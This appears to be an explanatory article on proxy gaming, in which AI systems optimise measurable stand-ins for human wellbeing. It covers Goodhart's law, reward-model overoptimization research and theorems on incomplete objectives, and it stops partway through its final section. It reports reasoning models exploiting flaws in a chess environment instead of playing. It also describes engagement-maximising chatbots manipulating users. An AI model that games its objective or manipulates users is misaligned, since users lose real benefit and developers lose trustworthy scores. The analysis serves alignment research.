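# Proxy gaming when one welfare measure stands in for another in an AI system's objective

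## What are welfare measures, and how does one come to stand in for another?

In artificial intelligence (AI), proxy gaming means raising a score in ways that do nothing for the goal behind it, or that damage that goal. Any system that developers build to benefit people is at risk, because nobody can measure wellbeing directly. The developers of a news feed, a tutoring program or a companion chatbot may want it to improve its users' lives, but they have to train it on something they can count, such as clicks, star ratings, minutes of use or survey answers. Such quantities are welfare measures when people use them to represent wellbeing. People use them because they tend to rise when users are doing well, but a system that gets very good at raising one may do so in ways that leave its users no better off, or worse off.

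Welfare measures are much older than machine learning, and so is the argument about what they ought to measure.

### Three accounts of wellbeing

Wellbeing, or welfare, is how well a person's life goes for that person. A life can be useful to others and still go badly for the person living it. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks's textbook on AI risk, describes three common accounts of what wellbeing is. Philosophers have not settled which is right.

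Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain, so health, knowledge and love are good for someone only so far as they lead to pleasure. A hedonist would point out that a devoted reader of the classics might stop valuing them if she saw proof that they made her less happy. Researchers in this tradition try to measure feelings as they happen, for instance with phone apps that prompt people during the day to record their emotions.

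On the preference-satisfaction account, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they prefer, whether or not it brings them pleasure. Standard economics relies on this account because economists can observe what people choose. Hendrycks also puts life-satisfaction surveys under this account because they record how people say their lives are going.

Objective-goods theorists hold that certain things make a life better regardless of what the person believes or wants. They disagree about which things these are, but health, relationships, knowledge and happiness are common choices. A related idea, that wellbeing is having the capability to live the kind of life one values, strongly influenced the Human Development Index, which economists use to compare countries.

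### Welfare measures before AI

Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up the market value of what a country produces. It became a welfare measure through its link to preferences. If people want higher incomes, an economist who wants to satisfy their preferences will look for policies that raise GDP. GDP leaves out unpaid work, so a paid nanny adds to it but a parent who looks after a child at home does not. It counts goods at full price even when they add little to anyone's life. It also doesn't measure who gets the gains or how long the country can sustain them. Hendrycks adds that measuring social value in money gives more weight to the preferences of the rich, who can pay more for what they want.

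Health economists use a narrower unit, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). It multiplies the time a person spends in each state of health by a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 is perfect health:

$$\text{QALYs} = \sum_i w_i\, t_i$$

Here $t_i$ is the number of years in state $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight of that state. Hendrycks gives 0.9 as a plausible weight for a year with asthma and about 0.7 for a year with a missing limb. Ten years with asthma then come to 9 QALYs, and a treatment that removed the asthma for those ten years would gain 1 QALY, the same as one extra year of perfect health. The weights rest on subjective judgement. A larger problem is that QALYs measure only health, so a program that ended a man's loneliness without changing his health would gain zero QALYs.

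Some researchers now use a wellbeing-adjusted life year, which weights each year of life by overall wellbeing. But to find that weight, they have to ask people how they are doing or use stand-ins such as income or the stress hormone cortisol, so they again have to choose a measure.

### Three kinds of preference

The word "preference" covers several things that can differ from one another. In Hendrycks's example, a woman says that she wants to eat healthily but orders a burger every evening. Her stated preference, what she says she wants, is for healthy food, while her revealed preference, what she chooses, is for burgers. Her idealized preference is what she would want if suitably informed. If fully understanding the costs and benefits would lead her to choose the healthy meal, then her stated preference was a better guide to her idealized preference than her revealed preference was.

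The opposite could also be true, because people sometimes state the preference that sounds admirable. Perhaps she says "healthy" because she is supposed to, and if she had all the facts, she would keep ordering burgers and stop feeling guilty. A delivery app that has only her order history cannot determine which is true of her.

AI developers have methods for learning two of the three kinds of preference. Inverse reinforcement learning uses revealed preferences, inferring the goal that a person's recorded behavior seems to serve. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses stated preferences. People rank a system's outputs, and training moves the system toward outputs like those ranked highly. Nobody can collect idealized preferences in the same way, because they concern what a person would want under conditions that don't exist. Hendrycks concedes that the idea is vague and that different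 ways of idealizing the same person may give different results. On the textbook's companion page, *Preferences*, idealization requires perfect judgment as well as perfect information. These are different requirements, because a smoker can know everything about cigarettes and still light one.

### Objectives, proxies and gaming

An AI system's objective is a number that training pushes up (or, with the sign reversed, a loss that training pushes down). The system produces an output, a program scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the system's internal settings to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This cycle repeats, often millions of times. Because every round needs a score, a goal that no one can score, such as a good life for the user, cannot serve as the objective.

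So the designers pick a proxy, a measurable quantity that they expect to go along with what they want. What they want is the target. Write $W(x)$ for the wellbeing that results when the system behaves in way $x$, and $P(x)$ for the proxy score. Training searches for an $x$ that makes $P(x)$ large. Proxy gaming is a move from $x$ to some other behavior $x'$ for which

$$P(x') > P(x) \quad \text{but} \quad W(x') \le W(x).$$

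AI researchers also speak of specification gaming or reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define the first as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their examples include King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that his food did too, and a student who copies a classmate's homework to get a good mark. Proxy gaming is the kind of specification gaming in which the objective is a proxy. The student is a case of it, because the mark stands in for learning, whereas Midas worded his wish badly.

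### From wellbeing to predicted clicks

A recommender is a system that chooses which posts, videos or products to show. Many recommenders rank items by how likely the user is to click on them. Between that number and the user's wellbeing lie several substitutions:

wellbeing → preference satisfaction → revealed preference → engagement → predicted clicks

A company may build a system that maximizes predicted clicks simply because it wants the advertising money, without having reasoned through these steps. But the steps would all have to hold for that system to be good for its users.

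Using preference satisfaction to stand in for wellbeing assumes that people are better off when they get what they prefer. On the preference account, that is true by definition. On the other accounts, it is a generalization with exceptions, since people can want things that bring them no pleasure and are not on any list of goods. Even a preference theorist has to decide whether a traveler who hopes that a stranger on his bus will have a good life is better off if the hope comes true but he never finds out.

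The next assumption is that choices show preferences. It is appealing because the developer does not have to guess what people want or overrule them for their own good. Hendrycks describes three ways in which it fails, which are misinformation, weakness of will, and manipulation. A man who unknowingly buys a defective used car did not prefer a defective car, because he was choosing between the options as he understood them. A smoker who wants to quit but lights up anyway shows weakness of will. Manipulation ranges from persuasive advertising to cults. An AI adviser could manipulate mildly by presenting a list of options that looks complete but omits one that its designer would rather the user did not consider. Misinformation and weakness of will would distort the record of choices even if no AI system existed, but a system whose score depends on people's choices can itself raise the score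 by manipulating them.

Engagement (recorded use of a product, such as clicks, replies, viewing time and return visits) then takes the place of choice. Hendrycks argues that people who keep talking to a chatbot are expressing a preference for more of what they are getting, so engagement can serve as a proxy for revealed preference. But a revealed preference means choosing one thing when another was available, and a usage log doesn't record the alternatives. It can show that a user stayed until two in the morning, but not whether they were passing up sleep, a friend or a duller app. Time spent is also ambiguous because a chatbot that answers a question properly at the first attempt will log less time than one that needs five. Hendrycks is more worried about tactics that look deliberate, such as showing users streams of ephemeral content, or turning distant after being friendly so that they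 come back for the warmth. He writes that a chatbot using these tactics might hold people for more hours without being good for their wellbeing.

A recommender also can't choose items by their actual engagement, because it has to decide what to show before the user reacts. Developers instead train a model on past logs to predict reactions such as clicks, and the recommender shows the items with the highest predictions. This assumes that clicks represent the rest of engagement, and that the predictions stay accurate for items unlike those in the logs. A misleading headline can draw clicks from people who have no interest in the article itself. According to Hendrycks, some YouTube creators used misleading titles and thumbnails to inflate viewing time, which the site used to make recommendations. The prediction model can also have errors, especially if it is small or its developers stopped training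 it early, and a strong enough optimizer may exploit them.

Errors can enter at every step. Hendrycks gives the example of a company that wants long-term profit. Management turns this goal into sales revenue and tracks quarterly sales volume. The sales department turns sales volume into finding potential customers and counts phone calls. The representatives make many short, useless calls, revenue falls, and long-term profit is in danger, although each substitution looked sensible on its own. A recommender at the end of its chain is in the same position as the representatives. Only the last number affects its training, so a click from a reader fooled by a thumbnail counts the same as a click from a delighted reader.

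A chatbot's objective often comes from stated preferences instead. Raters compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and training then adjusts the chatbot to raise its predicted ratings. The possible failures depend more on what raters have time to notice and what they like to hear.

### Goodhart's law and the difference between mismeasurement and gaming

People who discuss these failures nearly always mention Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, made the remark as a joke in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers the following year and lists Goodhart's paper as the first to refer to the law.

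Goodhart's joke came out of the Bank of England's experience with a new approach to monetary management, which the British authorities adopted in 1971. Goodhart (1984) calls that experience troublesome in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the conference paper. Before the change, the Bank's economists had found a stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding to argue that it could drop direct limits on lending and rely on interest rates instead. Within a couple of years, the relationship had broken down for the broad measure of money that the Bank preferred, though it held up for a narrower one. Goodhart put much of the blame on the new policy itself, which had encouraged banks to compete for deposits in new ways.

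Goodhart's law, in its usual academic wording, states that any observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know the version popularized by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hendrycks objects to the short version because it makes the failure sound all-or-nothing, when some proxies withstand pressure much better than others. The objection seems right, and it matters to anyone choosing a proxy.

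Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law concerns genuine correlations, not coincidences. Suppose that sales of wedding rings predict births a year or so later. The correlation is genuine, since couples buy rings, marry and have children. A government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would still fail, because people can marry without a ring and have children without marrying. Nobody cheats here, so the law covers more than gaming.

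Hendrycks retells a case of gaming from Hanoi in 1902. The French colonial administration offered a bounty for every dead rat and accepted the tail as proof. At first, a tail was decent evidence of a dead rat. Then people bred rats for their tails, or cut off the tail and let the animal go so that it could produce more rats. The number of tails ended up rising with the number of living rats.

An American healthcare algorithm estimated the health risks of some 200 million people, using past spending on similar patients as its proxy for health. A 2019 study showed that it rated Black patients healthier than they were because they had historically received fewer resources. Hendrycks discusses this case under proxy gaming, but by his own description the error was in the data before anyone optimized anything. Patients could suffer without anyone exploiting the gap between spending and health,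 whereas in Hanoi the optimization produced the error.

Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, isolate the second kind of error in a mathematical model. They assume that the training data contain no measurement errors, but that people then alter the inputs used for prediction, at a known cost to themselves, as loan applicants might if they learned what a lender's formula uses. Under these assumptions, standard methods of fitting the formula give biased predictions.

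Mismeasurement and gaming are connected. Suppose the proxy's score for a behavior $x$ is wellbeing plus an error, $P(x) = W(x) + e(x)$. If $e$ is the same for every behavior, like a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy, the behavior with the highest score is still the best one, so the system can't game the proxy. If $e$ varies with $x$, the system can raise its score by raising either $W$ or $e$, and training rewards both equally. The error may be tiny for behavior in the developers' data and large for behavior no one has tried. Comparing the proxy with the target on old data therefore detects mismeasurement far more reliably than gaming. For example, a click predictor can pass every test on last year's logs and start failing once headline writers learn what scores well.

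## Why does a measure that tracks wellbeing stop tracking it under strong optimization?

A click predictor that passed every test on last year's logs can fail in several ways once a system optimizes it, and some of these failures do far more damage than others. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

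Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the measure and the target correlate imperfectly. Suppose the maker of a meditation app tests a hundred versions and keeps the one whose users report the highest life satisfaction. The winner is probably better than average, but luck probably also raised its score, perhaps because its testers were having a good month. The maker will therefore overestimate how much good the app does. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone.

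In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes behavior outside the range in which the correlation held. A fitness app that maximizes minutes of exercise helps its users when it moves them from no exercise to an hour a day. If it gets them to six hours, they will have injuries and little time for anything else. The developers would not have seen this in data from ordinary users, because hardly any of them exercise for six hours a day.

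*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes causal Goodhart as the case where the relationship between proxy and goal isn't causal, so changing one may not change the other. For example, people in a good mood tend to write cheerful messages, but a phone keyboard that maximizes cheerful wording could learn to suggest exclamation marks, which would change the messages without changing anyone's mood. A government would make the same mistake if it restricted wedding-ring sales to lower the birth rate.

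Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone games the measure to serve their own aims. For example, a care home whose funding depends on residents' satisfaction can hand out the questionnaire just after the Christmas party. The rat breeders of Hanoi are another example. The AI system itself can also be the adversary if it is capable enough to manipulate whatever produces its score.

### How much of an apparent gain is real

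The regressional case is simple enough to work out exactly. Let $W$ be the wellbeing that a version of the meditation app produces, counted from the average version, and suppose that $W$ follows a normal distribution with variance 1. The survey score is $M = W + e$, where the error $e$ is also normal, has mean 0 and variance $s$, and is independent of $W$. The covariance of $W$ and $M$ is then 1 and the variance of $M$ is $1+s$, so the usual regression formula gives

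$$\mathbb{E}[W \mid M = m] = \frac{m}{1+s}.$$

With $s = 1$, the error varies as much as wellbeing does, and a version that scores 4 has an expected wellbeing of 2, so only half of the apparent gain is real. With $s = 1/4$, four fifths of it is real, and with $s = 3$, a quarter is.

Harder selection doesn't change that share. For $s = 1$, the expected results of keeping the top-scoring version are:

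| Versions tried | Winner's score | Winner's wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The gap between score and wellbeing grows from 1.1 to 3.4, so the maker's claims become increasingly inflated. But users are better off each time the maker tries more versions. Strathern's slogan is misleading here, because selecting on the measure still helps even though it has become a target.

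*Embedded Agency* describes this as the mechanism that seems easiest to beat, since Bayesian statistics provides the correction. A maker who knows $s$ can divide every score by $1+s$ and stop being disappointed. If all versions have equally noisy scores, the correction doesn't change which version wins. It matters more when the noise differs. If one version has five testers and another has five thousand, the maker should discount the first score much more heavily.

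### Errors with heavy tails

These reassuring numbers depend on the normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. A normal variable lands at least ten standard deviations above its mean about once in $10^{23}$ tries. Heavy-tailed distributions, such as power laws, produce extremes much more often. If the chance that the error exceeds $x$ falls off as $x^{-2.5}$, the error exceeds 10 about once in 300 tries.

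When wellbeing is normally distributed and has that power-law error added to it, a version that scores above 10 almost certainly owes its score to the error. Because the error is independent of wellbeing, its size doesn't indicate how good the version is. The winner's expected wellbeing is therefore close to the average of all the versions. As the winning score rises, it approaches that average, which is what the maker would expect from picking a version at random.

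El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, turned this idea into theorems. They too write the measure as the target plus a discrepancy, and for most of their results they assume that the discrepancy is independent of the target. They then keep only the top-scoring fraction of candidates and ask how the measure and the target correlate within that group as the fraction shrinks. In their terms, Goodhart's law is weak if this correlation goes to about zero, so that further optimization is useless, and strong if it turns negative, so that further optimization does harm. Which of these occurs depends on the tails:

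| Target | Error | Correlation among top scorers | Expected target as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Falls to zero very slowly | Keeps rising |
| Bounded | Exponential | Exactly zero past a threshold | Rises, then stays level |
| Bounded | Power law | Turns negative, then returns to zero | Rises, then falls back to the unselected average |
| Power law | Power law, thinner tail than the target's | Approaches 1 | Keeps rising |
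| Power law | Power law, much thicker tail than the target's | Turns negative | Rises, then falls |

Even when errors are independent of true quality, score and quality can be negatively correlated among candidates that pass a high threshold. This can happen with power-law errors because the larger the error needed to pass, the more the actual error typically exceeds it. A bad candidate needs a larger error than a good one, so when it passes, it tends to do so by a wider margin. The highest scores therefore belong disproportionately to bad candidates.

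El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive rough limits on how selective an optimizer should be when the target is bounded and the error follows a power law. If the measure and the target have a correlation of 0.9, which most developers would consider very good for a welfare measure, selecting a group smaller than about the top half can already be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

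If the measure's error is independent of wellbeing, optimizing too hard can undo earlier gains, but it can't leave people worse off, on average, than no selection would. A candidate with higher wellbeing needs less upward error to score above any given threshold, so the candidates that pass it are, on average, at least as good as candidates drawn at random.

### Errors that depend on the target

That protection disappears once the error depends on the target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of the target, yet the expected target falls without limit as selection tightens. They do this by making the error's tail slightly thicker where the target is lower. Extreme errors are then most common where the target is lowest, so extreme scores come mostly from there.

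Suppose a video service uses viewing time as its measure of viewers' wellbeing. Contented viewers watch for an hour or two and go to bed, whatever is on. Viewers who are depressed or can't sleep may also stop after an hour, but some will watch for fourteen hours. If the service looks for the programs with the longest sessions, it will find the ones that keep depressed or sleepless viewers watching.

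Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied dependence more systematically. When the target and the error are both normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, the expected target among candidates that score above a high threshold $m$ is approximately

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, m.$$

Setting $a=1$, $b=s$ and $c=0$ gives back $m/(1+s)$. The numerator is the covariance between the target and the measure. So if everything is normally distributed and the measure initially tracks wellbeing, selection keeps raising wellbeing even when the error depends on it. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign because the target keeps rising even though its correlation with the measure vanishes among top scorers.

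In the other case, the target averages 1 and cannot go below 0, and large power-law errors tend to occur where the target is small. As the threshold rises, the expected target falls toward 0, well below what a random pick would give. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. To judge the danger, a developer would therefore need to know which outcomes the large errors attach to, as well as how heavy the error's tail is.

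### Over-optimizing a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the standard experiment on this subject at OpenAI, using models from the GPT-3 series (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022). They wanted to track a true score while a language model optimized a proxy for it. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers by picking the higher-scoring answer in each. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

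They then optimized against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher. They tracked how far optimization had gone with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the optimized model's distribution of answers differs from the original model's.

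The proxy score kept climbing, whereas the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, returns to the original model's level at $d = \alpha/\beta$, and would fall below that level with further optimization. The researchers chose this formula using data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

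Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores took longer to fall. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization but reached its peak at almost the same distance. However, Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes.

Regressional Goodhart with normal error cannot by itself make the gold score turn down. Gao and colleagues use it to explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score. They attribute the downturn mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces answers unlike any that the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy that has learned to reward longer answers will keep doing so after extra length stops helping. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy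 deliberately, and they warned that their formulas might not hold for stronger models. That warning now looks sensible, given later tests cited in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025), in which reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were supposed to beat a chess engine and often exploited flaws in the chess environment instead.

The experiment's main weakness is that the gold score is itself the output of a model. The downturn shows one reward model diverging from another, and both used the same GPT-3 architecture. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what they want. A study of wellbeing would also have to account for the gap between what people want and what is good for them. The experiment therefore can't show where users' wellbeing would peak, or whether it would peak.

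### What later work confirmed and revised

Four years later, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of more data. Aouad and colleagues propose that the best achievable gold score grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only about 40 percent.

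Their theory also implies that developers should let the model drift from the original only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data grows. A plain logarithm fits some of their results about as well as the square root of a logarithm (very slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels), so the exact formula is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. They did not test human preferences, and their two optimization methods selected or reweighted existing answers without retraining the language model. Aouad and colleagues also report that others have found the same rise and fall when developers train directly on preference data, without a separate reward model.

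Developers commonly try to prevent over-optimization by subtracting a penalty from the reward based on the model's KL divergence from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty acted much like stopping training earlier. It did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, though they caution that this finding may depend on their settings.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a penalty on changes in behavior can fail completely when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed. For example, a chatbot might answer exactly as before, except that once in a million answers it writes something to which the reward model mistakenly gives a billion points. Its average reward would rise by a thousand points with no benefit to users, and the penalty would be tiny because its behavior has hardly changed. If the error is instead light-tailed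 and independent of the true value, loosening the penalty lets the true value rise without limit.

Kwa and colleagues then checked whether two open reward models produce light-tailed scores, partly by scoring 30,000 random strings and 16,000 strings written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. The researchers also think the independence assumption probably fails in practice.

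If light tails are typical of reward models, heavy-tailed noise is a poor explanation for the downturn that Gao and colleagues saw. Errors that depend on the kind of answer would explain it better. That explanation also fits their extremal account, in which the proxy fails on particular unfamiliar answers and optimization selects those answers.

### Running into a wall

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem of the artificial gold score by using environments small enough that they could specify the true reward themselves: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, branching trees, and random networks of up to 512 states. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, treated one as the truth, and blended the two to make proxies at various distances from it. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell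 as optimization of the proxy increased. This figure counts drops of any size and depends on the mix of environments and rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often the same would happen with a real recommender or chatbot. The experiments do show that the downturn can happen without noisy data or a neural network.

Their explanation is geometric. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and they describe each one by how often it takes each action in each state. The achievable combinations of these frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction through it. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction. While the policy can move that way, the true reward rises as long as its own direction is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and has to slide along it in whatever direction still raises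 the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

A made-up app that fills a user's free hour shows the same thing in two dimensions. It arranges $x$ minutes of calls with friends and $y$ minutes of short videos, with $x + y \le 60$. Wellbeing is $2x + y$, but the app maximizes clicks, which are $x + 3y$. The two directions are 45 degrees apart. Say the app starts with ten minutes of each. The fastest way to gain clicks is to add three minutes of video for every minute of calls, and this also improves the user's life:

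| | Calls | Videos | Clicks | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Hour is full | 20 | 40 | 140 | 80 |
| Clicks at maximum | 0 | 60 | 180 | 60 |

Once the hour is full, the app can gain clicks only by replacing calls with videos, and wellbeing falls. The measure was equally wrong at the start, but the mistake did no harm while there was room for more of both calls and videos.

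Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. The designers set an upper bound $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below $\sin\theta$ times its gain in the steepest direction. In the example, clicks rise by 3.16 per unit in the steepest direction, so with $\theta = 45°$ the cutoff is 2.24. Along the edge where the hour is full, clicks rise by only 1.41 per unit, so the rule stops the app at 20 minutes of calls and 40 of videos. Wellbeing is higher there than anywhere else on the app's path, although it would have been 120 with an hour of calls.

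In the experiments, the rule prevented the downturn every time, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. It loses reward because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle $\theta$ might fall. If wellbeing in the example had really been $x + 2y$, the last stretch would have raised it from 100 to 120, and the rule would have missed that gain. Choosing too small a $\theta$ is worse, since the guarantee then no longer holds and the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

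Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating $\theta$ from the amount of training data, or by having experts judge the true reward directly. For wellbeing, the second method requires experts who can tell how well someone's life is going, and their judgments may contain errors. Maier and colleagues argue more generally that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because nobody can write the true goal as a formula. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization.

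They are probably right that nobody can calculate the breaking point for something like wellbeing, but their claim that strong Goodhart is a plausible default goes beyond the evidence. The theorems cover particular families of distributions, as they acknowledge, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked mostly light-tailed. Someone would also have to set any limit on optimization without knowing the breaking point. A loose limit might take effect only after wellbeing had started to fall, and a tight one would give up real benefits, as early stopping does.

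## When does an incomplete measure make people worse off?

The click measure in the calls-and-videos example included both goods that mattered but gave them the wrong weights. Most welfare measures leave some goods out, as GDP leaves out unpaid care. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models what happens to the missing goods when an AI system keeps raising such a measure.

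In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute makes her better off. Resources are limited, so she can't have the maximum of everything. The designers give the system a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, perhaps because the others are hard to measure. The system then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the resources allow. It can take any route to that point.

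### An app that competes with sleep

Suppose that a person divides 10 units of time between app use $m$ and sleep $s$, and that her wellbeing is $\ln m + \ln s$. The logarithms mean that an extra unit of either does her more good when she has little of it. The app's objective is $m$ alone. She starts with 2 units of app use and 8 of sleep, and the app gradually gets her to use it more:

| App use (the proxy) | Sleep | Wellbeing |
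|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.18 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

The first 3 units that the app takes from her sleep raise her wellbeing overall. Each further unit lowers it, and at 8 units of app use it is back at its starting level. As her sleep nears zero, her wellbeing falls without limit while the app's score keeps rising.

An early trial would have looked like a success. If the company had tested a version that raised app use from 2 units to 4, it would have found that wellbeing also rose, from 2.77 to 3.18. Both findings would have been correct. But even a perfect measure of wellbeing would have shown no sign of the later fall, because nobody in the trial would have slept fewer than 6 units.

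Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a recommender whose designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. Utility rises, levels off and then falls. If the proxy is the sum of those two attributes, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, a total of 14.1, whereas an even split across all four would give 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every other pair of attributes as the proxy, and each one eventually left utility below its starting level.

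### Why the omitted goods run out

The person's utility in state $s$ is $U(s)$, where $s$ now lists all the attributes. A state is feasible if its cost $C(s)$ is at most zero and no attribute $i$ is below its floor $b_i$, the lowest value it can take. Both utility and cost rise with every attribute.

Now suppose the system has settled in a state where some attribute the proxy omits, such as sleep, is still above its floor. Reducing sleep slightly doesn't change the proxy, but it frees resources that the system could use to raise the proxy by improving an attribute it includes. So this state can't be the proxy's maximum. The same argument applies to every omitted attribute, so if the process settles anywhere, all of them must be at their floors.

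Draining the omitted goods isn't always harmful, since they may matter little. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns when it is. The theorem's condition is that, for every utility level $u$, the set

$$\{\,s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and }\ U(s) \ge u\,\}$$

is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, anyone who pushes the world far enough in any direction ends up somewhere either impossible or worse than $u$. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any level $u$, however bad, the process ends at $u$ or lower, provided that some omitted attribute has a low enough floor. If the condition fails, the guarantee fails too, because for some incomplete proxy the system can push the score as high as it will go and still keep returning to an acceptable level of utility.

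Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition that is easier to check. They define an attribute's sensitivity as

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on that attribute. If each sensitivity falls toward zero as the attribute grows, the set is compact, given that utility and cost are sums of separate terms for each attribute and that no attribute ever becomes almost free. In the app example the sensitivities are $1/m$ and $1/s$. Diminishing returns of this kind are common, so the condition is not exotic.

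### How far the omitted goods can fall

The proviso about floors does a lot of work. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that the theorem shows only that maximizing a proxy would be harmful if the floors were low enough, and they may not be. Suppose that the body forces the app's user to get some minimum of sleep. The outcome then depends on the minimum:

| Least possible sleep | Where the app stops (use, sleep) | Final wellbeing | Loss compared with the best split | Loss compared with the start |
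|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (9, 1) | 2.20 | 1.02 | 0.58 |
| 2 | (8, 2) | 2.77 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 3 | (7, 3) | 3.04 | 0.17 | −0.27 |

With a minimum of 3 units, the app overshoots the best split but still leaves her better off than it found her.

Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a lower limit. Suppose that the user's wellbeing is $ms/(1+ms)$, which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks her possible lives exactly as $\ln m + \ln s$ does. Her wellbeing starts at 0.94, peaks at 0.96, drops to 0.90 with one unit of sleep and approaches 0 as her sleep does. The theorem no longer applies, because every feasible life scores at least 0, but the app harms her in the same way. Neth is surely right that a limit on how bad life can get doesn't make proxies safe.

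Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness. Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its floor. The proxy's maximum then can't be the best feasible state. He compares this to bargaining, where a fair settlement wouldn't leave every absent party with nothing. Actual Balance, which is stronger, holds if some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. A system that fully maximizes the proxy then leaves people worse off than they are today. In the table, Minimal Balance holds in all three rows, but Actual Balance holds only in the first.

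Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it stipulates that losing the omitted good would be worse than the status quo, and the draining argument provides the remaining steps. It is still useful because designers can ask whether the objective omits any good whose loss nothing else could make up for. For an app that competes with sleep or friendship, the answer is probably yes. Actual Balance also requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, so it doesn't depend on the scale used to measure wellbeing.

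### Protecting what the objective omits, or updating it

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid this harm. One is to let the objective refer to the full state of the world, so that the system can hold every unmentioned attribute constant while it raises the others. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility, but the system can use only spare resources. If the app must leave sleep at 8 units in a 10-unit day, it can do nothing. If the day also had two idle units, the app could use those to raise wellbeing from 2.77 to 3.47. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that keeping a large and partly unknown set of attributes constant is hard.

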